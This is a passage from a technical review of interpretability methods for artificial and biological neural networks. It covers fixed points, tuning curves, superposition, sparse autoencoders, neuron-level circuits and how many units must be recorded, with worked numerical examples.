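To study the steps themselves, it helps to look at how the state of the population changes. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, did this for recurrent networks by looking for fixed points, which are states that the network stays in while its input is constant. If *F* gives the next state, then the quantity

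$$q(\mathbf{h}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|F(\mathbf{h}) - \mathbf{h}\|^2$$

is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the network changes slowly. (They wrote it for networks that change continuously.) They start from states that the network visits in use, and adjust each one to reduce *q*, leaving the weights alone. Repeating this from many starting states gives a map of the fixed points and slow points.

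They then approximate the network near each point by a linear system, whose eigenvalues show how a small disturbance changes over time. A disturbance in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5 halves at every step. It doubles if the eigenvalue is 2 and stays the same size if the eigenvalue is 1.

A single unit with the update rule $h \to \tanh(2h + \text{input})$ shows how this works. With no input, it has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. The eigenvalue is 2 at the middle point and 0.17 at the outer ones, so the unit moves away from 0 and settles at one of the other two. An input of −3 for one step takes it from 0.96 to −0.80, and from there it settles at −0.96. The unit is therefore a one-bit memory that stores the sign of the last strong input. Sussillo and Barak trained a larger network to store three such bits and found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination. Saddle points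 between them, which are stable in most directions but not all, guided the transitions from one memory to another.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) used the method on networks trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The networks had many units, but their states varied mostly along a few dimensions, and the fixed points lay approximately along a line. Positive words moved the state one way along the line, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The state's position on the line at the end of the review determined the network's classification.

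The eigenvalues explain how the networks retain information from the early words of a long review. An eigenvalue of 0.99 preserves 37% of a word's effect after 100 more words, while an eigenvalue of 0.9 preserves less than 0.01%. The networks had an eigenvalue close to 1 along the line and smaller ones in most other directions, so they kept a running total of sentiment and discarded most other details. This is a short explanation of a network with many weights, but it is incomplete because a running total alone would not reverse "good" after "not".

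Fixed-point analysis requires calculating the next state from any chosen state, including states the network never reaches, so a recording alone is not enough. An investigator can do this for an artificial network by running its update rule, but for a brain she would first have to fit a model to the recordings, and the fixed points would be those of the model.

### What recurs across networks

In a second study from 2019, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of networks with different architectures on the same few tasks. The geometry of the activations varied considerably with the architecture, so similarity scores could distinguish networks that had learned the same task. But the arrangement of fixed points, the transitions between them and the linear behaviour around them were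 mostly the same. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two networks work differently. Nor is a high score strong evidence that their units have the same roles, as the networks with rotated activations show.

Transformers can't be compared as directly, because they pass activations through a fixed stack of layers rather than applying one update rule repeatedly. Researchers have mostly compared their geometry. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests whether different language models arrange words in the same way apart from a rotation. It finds the rotation that best maps one model's word vectors onto another's and scores the match, with 1 for a perfect fit. In late layers, the score between language models was 0.77. This should be compared with 0.40, the score for randomly paired words, because a rotation in many dimensions can partly fit even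 mismatched words.

The same work also tests whether the models respond similarly to interventions. Pushing a model along the Jacobian-lens direction for one word also changes its readings for other words. If two models differed only by a rotation, these side effects would match. Between models from different families, the side effects had correlations of 0.44 to 0.51 in the J-space and 0.62 to 0.68 in the activations. The models are similar well beyond chance, but they differ by more than a rotation.

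## What do recordings of single units reveal?

Most population summaries leave out how a network divides information among its units. A recording of one unit shows that unit's share of the information, though often in a form that is hard to interpret. Neurophysiologists have used such recordings for about a century, and people who study artificial networks have borrowed one of their main tools, the tuning curve.

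### Tuning curves

A tuning curve is a graph of a cell's average response against some property of the stimulus. To measure one in the visual cortex, an experimenter shows an animal bars at many angles, repeats each angle because the response varies from one showing to the next, and plots the mean firing rate for each angle. A cell might fire 40 times a second for a vertical bar, 20 times for a bar tilted by 20 degrees, and hardly at all for a horizontal one. Physiologists have found cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving objects, nicknamed bug detectors, and cells in the human temporal cortex that respond to particular people's faces.

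A tuning curve shows how a cell responds to only the property that the experimenter varied, and it doesn't establish what the cell is for. Jonas and Kording found tuned transistors in the microprocessor they studied. If a physiologist finds a cell that responds to a particular face, many other cells probably respond to it too. She records one cell at a time in an area with hundreds of thousands of them, so she would be very unlikely to find the cell if it were the only one.

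### Matching units to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search for tuned units in image classifiers. They worked with convolutional networks, where each unit applies the same weights at every position in an image, so that its activations form a map. They also had a collection of images in which people had labelled regions with more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with the regions labelled with each concept. The score is the area that the two have in common divided by the area that either one covers:

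$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|\text{marked} \cap \text{labelled}|}{|\text{marked} \cup \text{labelled}|}.$$

If a unit marks 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 150, and the two overlap on 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share 8% of their pixels. The researchers report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

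They also asked people whether the labels were right. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the collection had few names for the simple patterns these units respond to. These percentages exclude units that people had found hard to label, which made up about a quarter of the last layer.

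Their most informative experiment tested whether single units are special. They used a rotation to replace the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network's outputs don't change, and the two versions are identical by a similarity score such as CKA. But the rotation reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%. So in this network, concepts line up with units far more often than with arbitrary directions.

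*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. It also points out that a match, like an accurate probe, doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for that concept.

### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units to find out whether the selective ones matter more. They adapted a selectivity index from neuroscience:

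$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation over the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for the other classes has a selectivity index of 0.5. The index is 1 if the unit is active for only one class and 0 if its average is the same for every class.

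One study used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers held one unit at a time at zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted the damage (a rank correlation of 0.095). In the 11-layer network the correlation was −0.428, so removing the less selective units tended to do more harm. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units again mattered no more than the others.

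The counting network for XOR shows how an unselective unit can be the more important one. Treat "the bits differ" and "the bits match" as the two classes:

| Unit | Mean if bits differ | Mean if bits match | Selectivity | Outputs on (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) without it | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, −2 | 3 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 |

The unit $h_1$ counts the ones. Its selectivity is zero because neither class has more ones on average. But $h_2$ only corrects that count, so it is of little use without $h_1$.

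Morcos and colleagues concluded, partly from two other findings, that highly selective units might even harm a network. When units were removed, networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. This suggests that networks that generalise well depend less on any single unit. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales each unit's activations, made networks more robust to losing units and made the units less selective.

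Later work narrowed the conclusion. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured the loss of accuracy on each class separately and found that some units matter a great deal for a few classes. Removing a single unit had more specialised effects than removing a random direction, but the two differed little in their effect on overall accuracy. Measuring only overall accuracy can therefore miss what a unit does.

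Redundancy can also hide a unit's contribution. Suppose two units are identical cat detectors, each with activation 1 on a picture of a cat. The network adds them to get a cat score of 2, against a dog score of 0.8. Removing either detector leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it to "dog". *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and others confirmed the result for single units, but found that selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when they removed several units together. Removing a unit also tests a network that was trained with the unit in place. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised selectivity during training instead.

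Units can also be selective for features other than class. A unit that responds only to vertical edges can have a class selectivity near zero, because most kinds of object have vertical edges. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites a study by Ukita in which removing units tuned to orientation did more damage than removing untuned ones. Morcos and colleagues had measured only class selectivity, and said so. Their result is good evidence that we can't infer a unit's importance from its class selectivity, but weak evidence that tuned units are unimportant.

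### Robinson's argument

David Robinson, who studied the control of eye movements, had been more pessimistic in 1992. In *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function*, he concluded that explaining a real neural network cell by cell is futile. He observed that engineers use neural networks for systems too complicated for their usual methods and don't expect to make sense of the hidden units, yet physiologists spend their careers recording from the equivalent cells. He thought a hidden unit carries only scraps of signals, which offer no more than "arcane hints" about what the network does, and that knowing what a system does tells us almost nothing about what to expect from a given cell. He used small models of eye-movement circuits to argue that units become harder to interpret as tasks become more complex.

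A simple signal could be spread across cells that each mix it with something else. Suppose one cell carries the eye's position plus its speed, and another carries position minus speed. A third cell that adds them receives exactly twice the position, but a physiologist recording from either of the first two would see position and speed mixed together.

The main argument for studying single units is that the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. ReLU therefore affects the directions of the units differently from other directions, which gives us some reason to expect features to line up with units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of directions a privileged basis.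 The argument doesn't apply to a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, because no nonlinear function acts on its entries one by one. We therefore have no particular reason to expect single entries to be meaningful.

In brains, the neuron is also a physical unit, and physiologists have changed an animal's behaviour by stimulating a single one. The 80% fall in Bau and colleagues' rotation test is also hard to reconcile with the idea that hidden units carry only fragments of information. Robinson may still have been right about complexity. Elhage and colleagues say that many units in vision networks respond to one clear thing, but that such units seem to be rare in large language models. They propose a specific reason for this, which suggests a way to recover the signals.

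### Three features in two units

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so that features have to share. Elhage and colleagues studied it in a small network that compresses a list of features **x** into fewer activations **h** and then tries to recover the list:

$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}).$$

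Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. To fit three features into two units, we can point them 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and set the bias **b** to zero. Each feature then reads back fully in its own direction and as −0.5 in the other two:

| Features present | Activations of the two units | Read back | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
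| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is present, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are present, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel completely. The first unit responds to all three features, so anyone who recorded from it alone would struggle to say what it is for.

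The arrangement is worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. The average squared error of the 120-degree arrangement is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. If the network instead gives each of two features its own unit and always guesses *p* for the third, the error is $p(1-p)$. At *p* = 0.05, the error is 0.004 with sharing and 0.048 without it, about twelve times larger. At *p* = 0.5, the error is 0.56 with sharing and 0.25 without it. The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/3.

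The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained behaved similarly. When all features were usually present, a network with five features and two units kept the two most important features and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) has since proved that features in these toy networks must form regular arrangements if the network uses all of its capacity.

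These networks only had to copy their inputs, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks. Finding polysemantic units doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. One of the two-unit networks used to illustrate similarity scores had only two features, colour and size, but each unit responded to both because the features' directions didn't line up with the units.

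### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a few features are present at a time and each has its own direction, it may be possible to find those directions from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to do this. It turns the activations **h** into a much longer list **z**, whose entries researchers call latents, and then tries to rebuild **h** from it:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

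Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1\right].$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the latents' absolute values, weighted by $\lambda$. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents instead. Each latent has a direction, given by its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the inputs on which it is most active, and often have a language model do this.

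The 120-degree example shows why the penalty helps. If the latents' directions match the three features, the autoencoder can rebuild the second feature, (−0.5, 0.87), with one latent at 1, for a penalty of $\lambda$. If the directions lie along the two units' axes, it needs latents of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37$\lambda$. The loss therefore favours the true features. But suppose the first two features often occur together, which gives (0.5, 0.87). Rebuilding that from the true features incurs a penalty of 2$\lambda$, whereas an extra latent pointing at it incurs only $\lambda$, so the autoencoder can lower its loss by adding a latent for the pair, even though the pair is not a true feature.

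A transcoder has the same structure and penalty as an SAE, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from its input rather than to reconstruct the input. If $m(\mathbf{h})$ is the layer's output, the first term of the loss becomes $\|m(\mathbf{h}) - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2$. Because a transcoder approximates a step of the computation, rather than describing the activations at one point as an SAE does, its weights can link features before the step to features after it.

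### Tests against random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data whose features they knew. The data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present in each example. They set the SAEs to use the correct total number of features and the correct number per example. They counted a feature as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, one of the four SAE designs found 99.9% of them. The other three found almost none (3 out of 3,200 in one case) but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems likely in real networks, the best design found 43% and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. All four explained 71% of the variance.

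A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the features are right. We don't know the true features of a real language model, so the next best test is to compare the results with those from a system that has no features to find.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters whose weights were random. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to judge which words in new text would activate that latent. In many settings, especially with the larger models, these descriptions worked about as well for random transformers as for trained ones. This may be because a random network still responds consistently to each word, so an autoencoder can find a latent for "the" in a network that has learned nothing. However,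 latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract features, whereas latents in random models responded mostly to one or a few words at every depth.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, they fixed the latents' directions at random values. In another, each direction could move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting value stayed at or above 0.8. In a third, they fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent is active. The scores were close to those of fully trained autoencoders:

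| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading a concept from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a fact by changing latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the "partly random" autoencoder, a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to move by 37 degrees, so training can still determine 36% of its squared length. The rest of the autoencoder was also free to adapt. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) included a stricter baseline with random latents, which scored well below a real SAE on all six benchmarks tested. So SAEs do learn something from a trained network. But on two of the benchmarks the random version still scored about 0.74, which could be mistaken for a mediocre result from a real SAE. Scores on three of the six also didn't change when the latents' directions were shuffled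 so that each latent was paired with the wrong one.

### Circuits made of single units

These problems have revived interest in the units themselves. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers had dismissed single units because they examined the wrong activations. Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, a block in which a matrix turns the activations of hidden units into the block's output. Earlier comparisons with SAEs treated each number in that output as a neuron. The output has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its individual numbers to be meaningful. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden units' activations, from before the matrix.

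Researchers looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right form of a verb, such as "are" after "The parents". To test a set of units, they held all the other MLP units at their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Building the circuits from MLP activations instead of MLP outputs made them about 100 times smaller. When the researchers also used a better method to estimate each unit's effect, about 200 units preserved nearly all of the preference, which is comparable to circuits made of SAE latents.

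Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method picked out 257 units. Using the units' automatically written descriptions, they chose 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one of two units for Texas and one of four units for "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas units made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activations of any group except the one labelled "state" altered the model's top answer. For more than half of 50 such questions, changing a single unit was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

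This is good evidence that a few units can control a behaviour, but weaker evidence that the units are meaningful, because a unit could be essential to verb agreement and also respond to a dozen unrelated things in other texts. The 23 units were chosen because their descriptions made sense, and nobody has explained the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

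Researchers can also train a network so that its units are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. The circuits in these models often contained units that matched natural concepts, with simple connections between them. But making the weights sparser also made the models less capable, and the method doesn't explain models already trained in the usual way.

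### Splitting the weights

SAEs split activations into parts, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers developed methods that split the weights instead. The aim is to write a network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

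The left-hand piece triples whatever the two inputs have in common, and the other passes on the difference between them. On the input (1, 1), the left-hand piece gives (3, 3) and the other gives zero. On (1, −1), the left-hand piece gives zero and the other gives (1, −1). Every weight in the original matrix contributes to both operations, so looking at the weights one at a time would not separate them.

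This approach is attractive because the pieces describe what the network does to its activations and can add up to the original weights exactly, whereas an SAE nearly always leaves part of the activations unexplained. But a matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. If the inputs were always (1, 0) or (0, 1), it would be better to split this matrix into its two columns, since only one column would matter at a time. Choosing the right split therefore requires some knowledge of the inputs, so a method of this kind could also find pieces that reflect the data more than anything the network learned. Random transformers raise the same concern about SAEs.

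### How to choose between them

Units, latents and pieces of weights are competing candidates for the basic parts of a network, and the usual scores are not enough to choose between them. A fair comparison would start with networks whose features are known, because if a method misses more than 90% of those features, there is little reason to trust it on other networks. It would also test a random network and a random version of the method, and count only the improvement over those baselines.

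The most convincing test would be prediction. For the same behaviour, an investigator could build circuits of equal size, one from each kind of component, and predict what changing each component should do on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. She would then make the changes in the original network and count how many predictions were correct. Arora and colleagues took a small step in this direction with their experiments on the six groups, and they ask that every new dictionary method be compared with plain MLP units. If units did as well as latents, there would be little reason to train an autoencoder and accept its errors.

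Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give a unit of its own, though they admit this is slightly circular. The definition still suggests another test. If the latents found in a small network are real features, many of them should appear as single units in larger networks trained on the same data, and latents from a random network should do so much less often.

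## How many units must be recorded?

Anyone with white-box access to an artificial network can record every unit, but physiologists usually record a few hundred nerve cells from circuits that contain millions or billions. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, noted that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1960s. At that rate, physiologists would need another 100 to 200 years to record whole circuits. Artificial networks are well suited to testing how much a small sample can reveal, because an investigator can analyse only some of the units and then check her conclusions against the whole network.

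### Predicting the output from part of a layer

Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019), in *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings*, did this with two networks that recognise handwritten digits. One had four hidden layers of 128 units each. The other had seven hidden layers, with 512, 256, 256, 128, 128, 128 and 128 units. Both had one output unit per digit and labelled more than 97% of test images correctly.

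The researchers simulated a physiologist who can record only part of a layer at a time. They picked a random subset of units in one hidden layer and recorded their activations, along with all ten outputs, on a batch of images. They then repeated this with other random subsets, usually recording ten subsets in total. After pooling the recordings, they replaced each missing activation with that unit's average and trained a small new network to predict the outputs. Filling the gaps with averages beat the more elaborate methods they tried in almost every setting.

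They also fixed the total number of recorded activations, so that recording more units meant showing fewer images. For example, 10,000 activations could come from 100 units on 100 images or 10 units on 1,000 images. Larger subsets of units still gave smaller errors, but once a subset contained about 20% of the layer, the error was nearly as low as with the whole layer. Wider layers needed a smaller percentage.

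Ten random subsets, each containing 20% of the layer's units, together miss only about 11% of the layer ($0.8^{10}$), so the researchers recorded most of the units at some point. They could not usefully predict the outputs from a single small subset, which means this result doesn't show that the other 80% of the units could be ignored.

### Many small recordings

Arani and colleagues found that many recordings of small subsets could do about as well as a few recordings of large ones when the total amount of data was roughly the same. Extra subsets helped most when each subset was small, though the improvement was not perfectly steady.

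For example, suppose an output is the sum of two units' activations, which vary independently. In one session, an investigator records the first unit and finds that the output rises by 1, on average, when that unit's activation rises by 1. In another session, she finds the same for the second unit. She now knows both weights, although she never recorded the units together.

If the units are correlated, the method can give the wrong weights. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the output rises by 1.5 on average for each rise of 1 in either unit, because the other unit tends to rise too. She would need to record both at once to get the right weights. In the digit experiment, ten subsets of 20% would include both units of only about a third of all pairs. The predictions were still good, so the task evidently didn't depend on getting every such weight right.

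Some discoveries require simultaneous recording. The 2021 review *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* gives the example of replay in the hippocampus, where cells fire in an order that repeats an animal's earlier experience, forwards or backwards. It points out that researchers could find replay only from the relative timing of cells they recorded together.

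### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

Arani and colleagues count a system as understood if a model predicts its outputs with a small error, which is a much weaker standard than recovering the mechanism. Their predicting network had three hidden layers of 16 units regardless of which layer they recorded, so its structure had no particular relation to the layers it modelled.

In the counting network for XOR, a flexible model that is given only $h_1$, the unit that counts the ones, can predict the output perfectly by outputting 1 when $h_1$ is 1 and 0 otherwise. But the model leaves out $h_2$, so it doesn't reveal that the network would fail on (1,1) without that unit.

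Even prediction may require recording far more cells in a brain. Arani and colleagues predicted the velocity of a monkey's hand from recordings of 172 neurons in its premotor cortex. The error fell as they included more neurons and never levelled off. The researchers suspect that digits make the problem unusually easy, because people draw each digit in only a few standard ways.

### Why a few neurons can be enough

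Gao and colleagues have a theory of when a small sample is enough. It starts from the dimensionality of the recordings, meaning the number of patterns across neurons needed to account for most of the variance. They reviewed 20 experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects and found that this number was usually far smaller than the number of neurons. In one case, 12 dimensions captured a large share of the variance in 993 neurons.

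They argue that the tasks, rather than the brains, may be what is simple. Suppose a monkey takes *T* = 600 milliseconds to reach for a target, and the experimenter averages the activity over many reaches. The activity takes a certain time $\tau$ to change appreciably, so it can explore only so many dimensions before the reach is over. The limit, which they call the neural task complexity, is

$$\mathrm{NTC} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{T}{\tau}.$$

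If $\tau$ were 60 milliseconds, the limit would be about 8, however many neurons the experimenter recorded. If the monkey reaches in different directions, the limit is multiplied by a second factor for the angle. Activity that changes appreciably every 60 milliseconds and every 90 degrees can form about 10 × 4 = 40 distinct patterns, up to a constant factor. To find more dimensions, the experimenter has to make the task more complex.

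A second theorem gives the number of neurons needed to recover the shape of the activity, including the distances between its states. For a fixed percentage error, this number is proportional to

$$K \log(\mathrm{NTC}),$$

where *K* is the number of task parameters (two in this example, time and angle). The total number of neurons in the circuit doesn't appear. Because of the logarithm, raising the complexity from 40 to 1,600 only doubles the number of neurons required. Gao and colleagues confirmed the theory's predictions with recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions.

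The theorem assumes that the activity is oriented randomly with respect to single neurons, so that nearly every neuron carries some of every signal. If instead only 10 neurons out of 10,000 carry the signal, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including any of them. Bau and colleagues' rotation test is evidence against random orientation in at least one image classifier.

Averaging over trials also hides the noise. In *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli worked out a rough condition for single trials when the activity lies near a *K*-dimensional subspace. With *M* neurons, *P* trials and a signal-to-noise ratio SNR, it is enough that *M* and *P* both exceed *K* and that

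$$\mathrm{SNR}\,\sqrt{MP} > K.$$

For 20 dimensions and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, the number of neurons multiplied by the number of trials (*MP*) must exceed 40,000. An experimenter could therefore record slightly more than 100 neurons over 400 trials, or slightly more than 400 neurons over 100 trials.

It is less clear how far the theory applies outside tightly controlled tasks. *Characterizing the nonlinear structure of shared variability in cortical neuron populations* (2019) reports higher dimensionality in the prefrontal cortex of animals doing a task than in the visual cortex of anaesthetised ones. Task complexity could explain the difference, but so could movements and other behaviour unrelated to the task. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates about 30 dimensions for the roundworm, hundreds for the zebrafish and between 10,000 and a million for the mouse. These estimates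 grow as a power of the number of neurons measured, and the mouse figures are extrapolations. A small sample of neurons may therefore be enough to study a monkey reaching in eight directions, but still miss most of what a mouse's brain does.

### Inferring connections from activity

Even an accurate picture of the activity doesn't show which units are connected. Suppose unit A drives B and B drives C, with no connection from A to C. If each connection passes on 10% of a unit's activity, A's effect on C is only 1%, which is easy to distinguish from the 10% effect of a direct connection. If each passes on 90%, the indirect effect is 81%, and A looks as if it drives C directly. An investigator who also records B can try to subtract its contribution, but when A and B are nearly always active together, she has little data for telling their effects apart.

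Strongly recurrent networks have many such indirect paths, because activity travels round loops. *SPIDER* (2026), which presents a method for combining incomplete recordings, cites a 2020 paper by Das and Fiete on the systematic errors this produces in inferred connections. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) shows in simulation how the errors can arise. Its method recovered the connections of a weakly coupled network from its activity. When a few "command" neurons that strongly drove the rest were added, the cells began to fire in synchrony. The recordings then contained too few different patterns, and the estimates were wrong even for the weak connections.

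*Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) warns that inferred connections may change when the activity changes, even if the wiring stays the same. It also cites earlier findings that network-wide bursts impair the inference, which works better on the activity between bursts.

*Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its reconstructed connection strengths correlated with the true ones at 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones. The underlying theory places conditions on the connections, the state of the network and the way its cells generate spikes. An investigator can therefore infer wiring from activity, but she needs good reason to think that her circuit meets these conditions, and the recording alone may not provide it.

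### When one or two units are hidden

Leaving out a single unit can make a property of the mechanism impossible to measure. He and colleagues studied this in small parity networks, in which each unit computes the parity of all the others and sometimes gets it wrong. They set the starting state of all four units in a network, let it update once and recorded three of them. The recorded units' new states depend on the hidden unit's starting state, which the experimenters chose. The hidden unit's mistakes affect only its own next state, which isn't recorded, so its reliability has no effect on the data.

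When the three recorded units are each right about 82% of the time, the same data are compatible with any integrated information from 0 to 1.13 bits. It is 0 if the hidden unit ignores its inputs, and 1.13 only if all four units are exactly equally reliable. Without that coincidence, the range still reaches 1.04 bits. He and colleagues prove that any valid 95% confidence interval must be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however many trials the experimenter runs. The largest possible value for four units is 1.21 bits, so she learns very little from the interval. The minimum width is smaller for some other reliabilities, about 0.3 bits in one example.

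Letting the network update twice solves this problem, because the hidden unit's mistakes then reach the other units. On a reliability scale from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (always right), two-step recordings reveal the reliabilities of the three recorded units and the product of all four. In the recurrent network that He and colleagues matched with a chain, the recorded units have reliabilities of 0.56, 0.60 and 0.66, and the overall product is 0.155. Dividing that product by the three recorded reliabilities gives 0.70 for the hidden unit. But the signal is faint, since lowering a hidden unit's reliability by 3 percentage points changed the probability of any recorded pattern by less than 1 percentage point.

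With two hidden units out of five, longer recordings no longer help, as the earlier example of reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 against 0.64 and 0.5 showed. The reason is that the recorded units are affected only by the parity of the hidden pair, which comes out wrong when exactly one of the two makes a mistake. Values of 0.8 and 0.4 on the same scale mean mistakes on 10% and 30% of updates, so the parity is wrong with probability

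$$0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.34.$$

Values of 0.64 and 0.5 mean mistakes on 18% and 25% of updates, and

$$0.18 \times 0.75 + 0.82 \times 0.25 = 0.34.$$

Setting one hidden unit by hand reveals the difference between the networks because that unit can't make a mistake on that step, so any error in the parity must come from the other hidden unit. Such errors occur 10% of the time in one network and 18% in the other. The difference reaches the recorded units by the next update, but it changes their probabilities by less than 2 percentage points, so she still needs many trials.

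### Networks whose wiring is known

Researchers can now map the wiring, or connectome, of some small brains, which changes what a partial recording can establish. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied what remains unknown when the connectome is given but the cells' physiological properties are not. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" with the same connections. Their full paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that the wiring was often not enough to determine the activity, even for networks performing a specific task.

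In a seminar listed by World Wide (2024), Beiran reported that recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove this ambiguity, so that the student matches the teacher in the unrecorded neurons too. For example, suppose that in a chain of two units, the first multiplies the input by one unknown factor and the second multiplies the result by another. If an input of 1 produces an output of 6, the factors could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. Recording the first unit once is enough to determine both. The theory behind this result also ranks neurons by how much recording each one would reveal about the rest, so an experimenter need not choose them at random as Arani and colleagues did.

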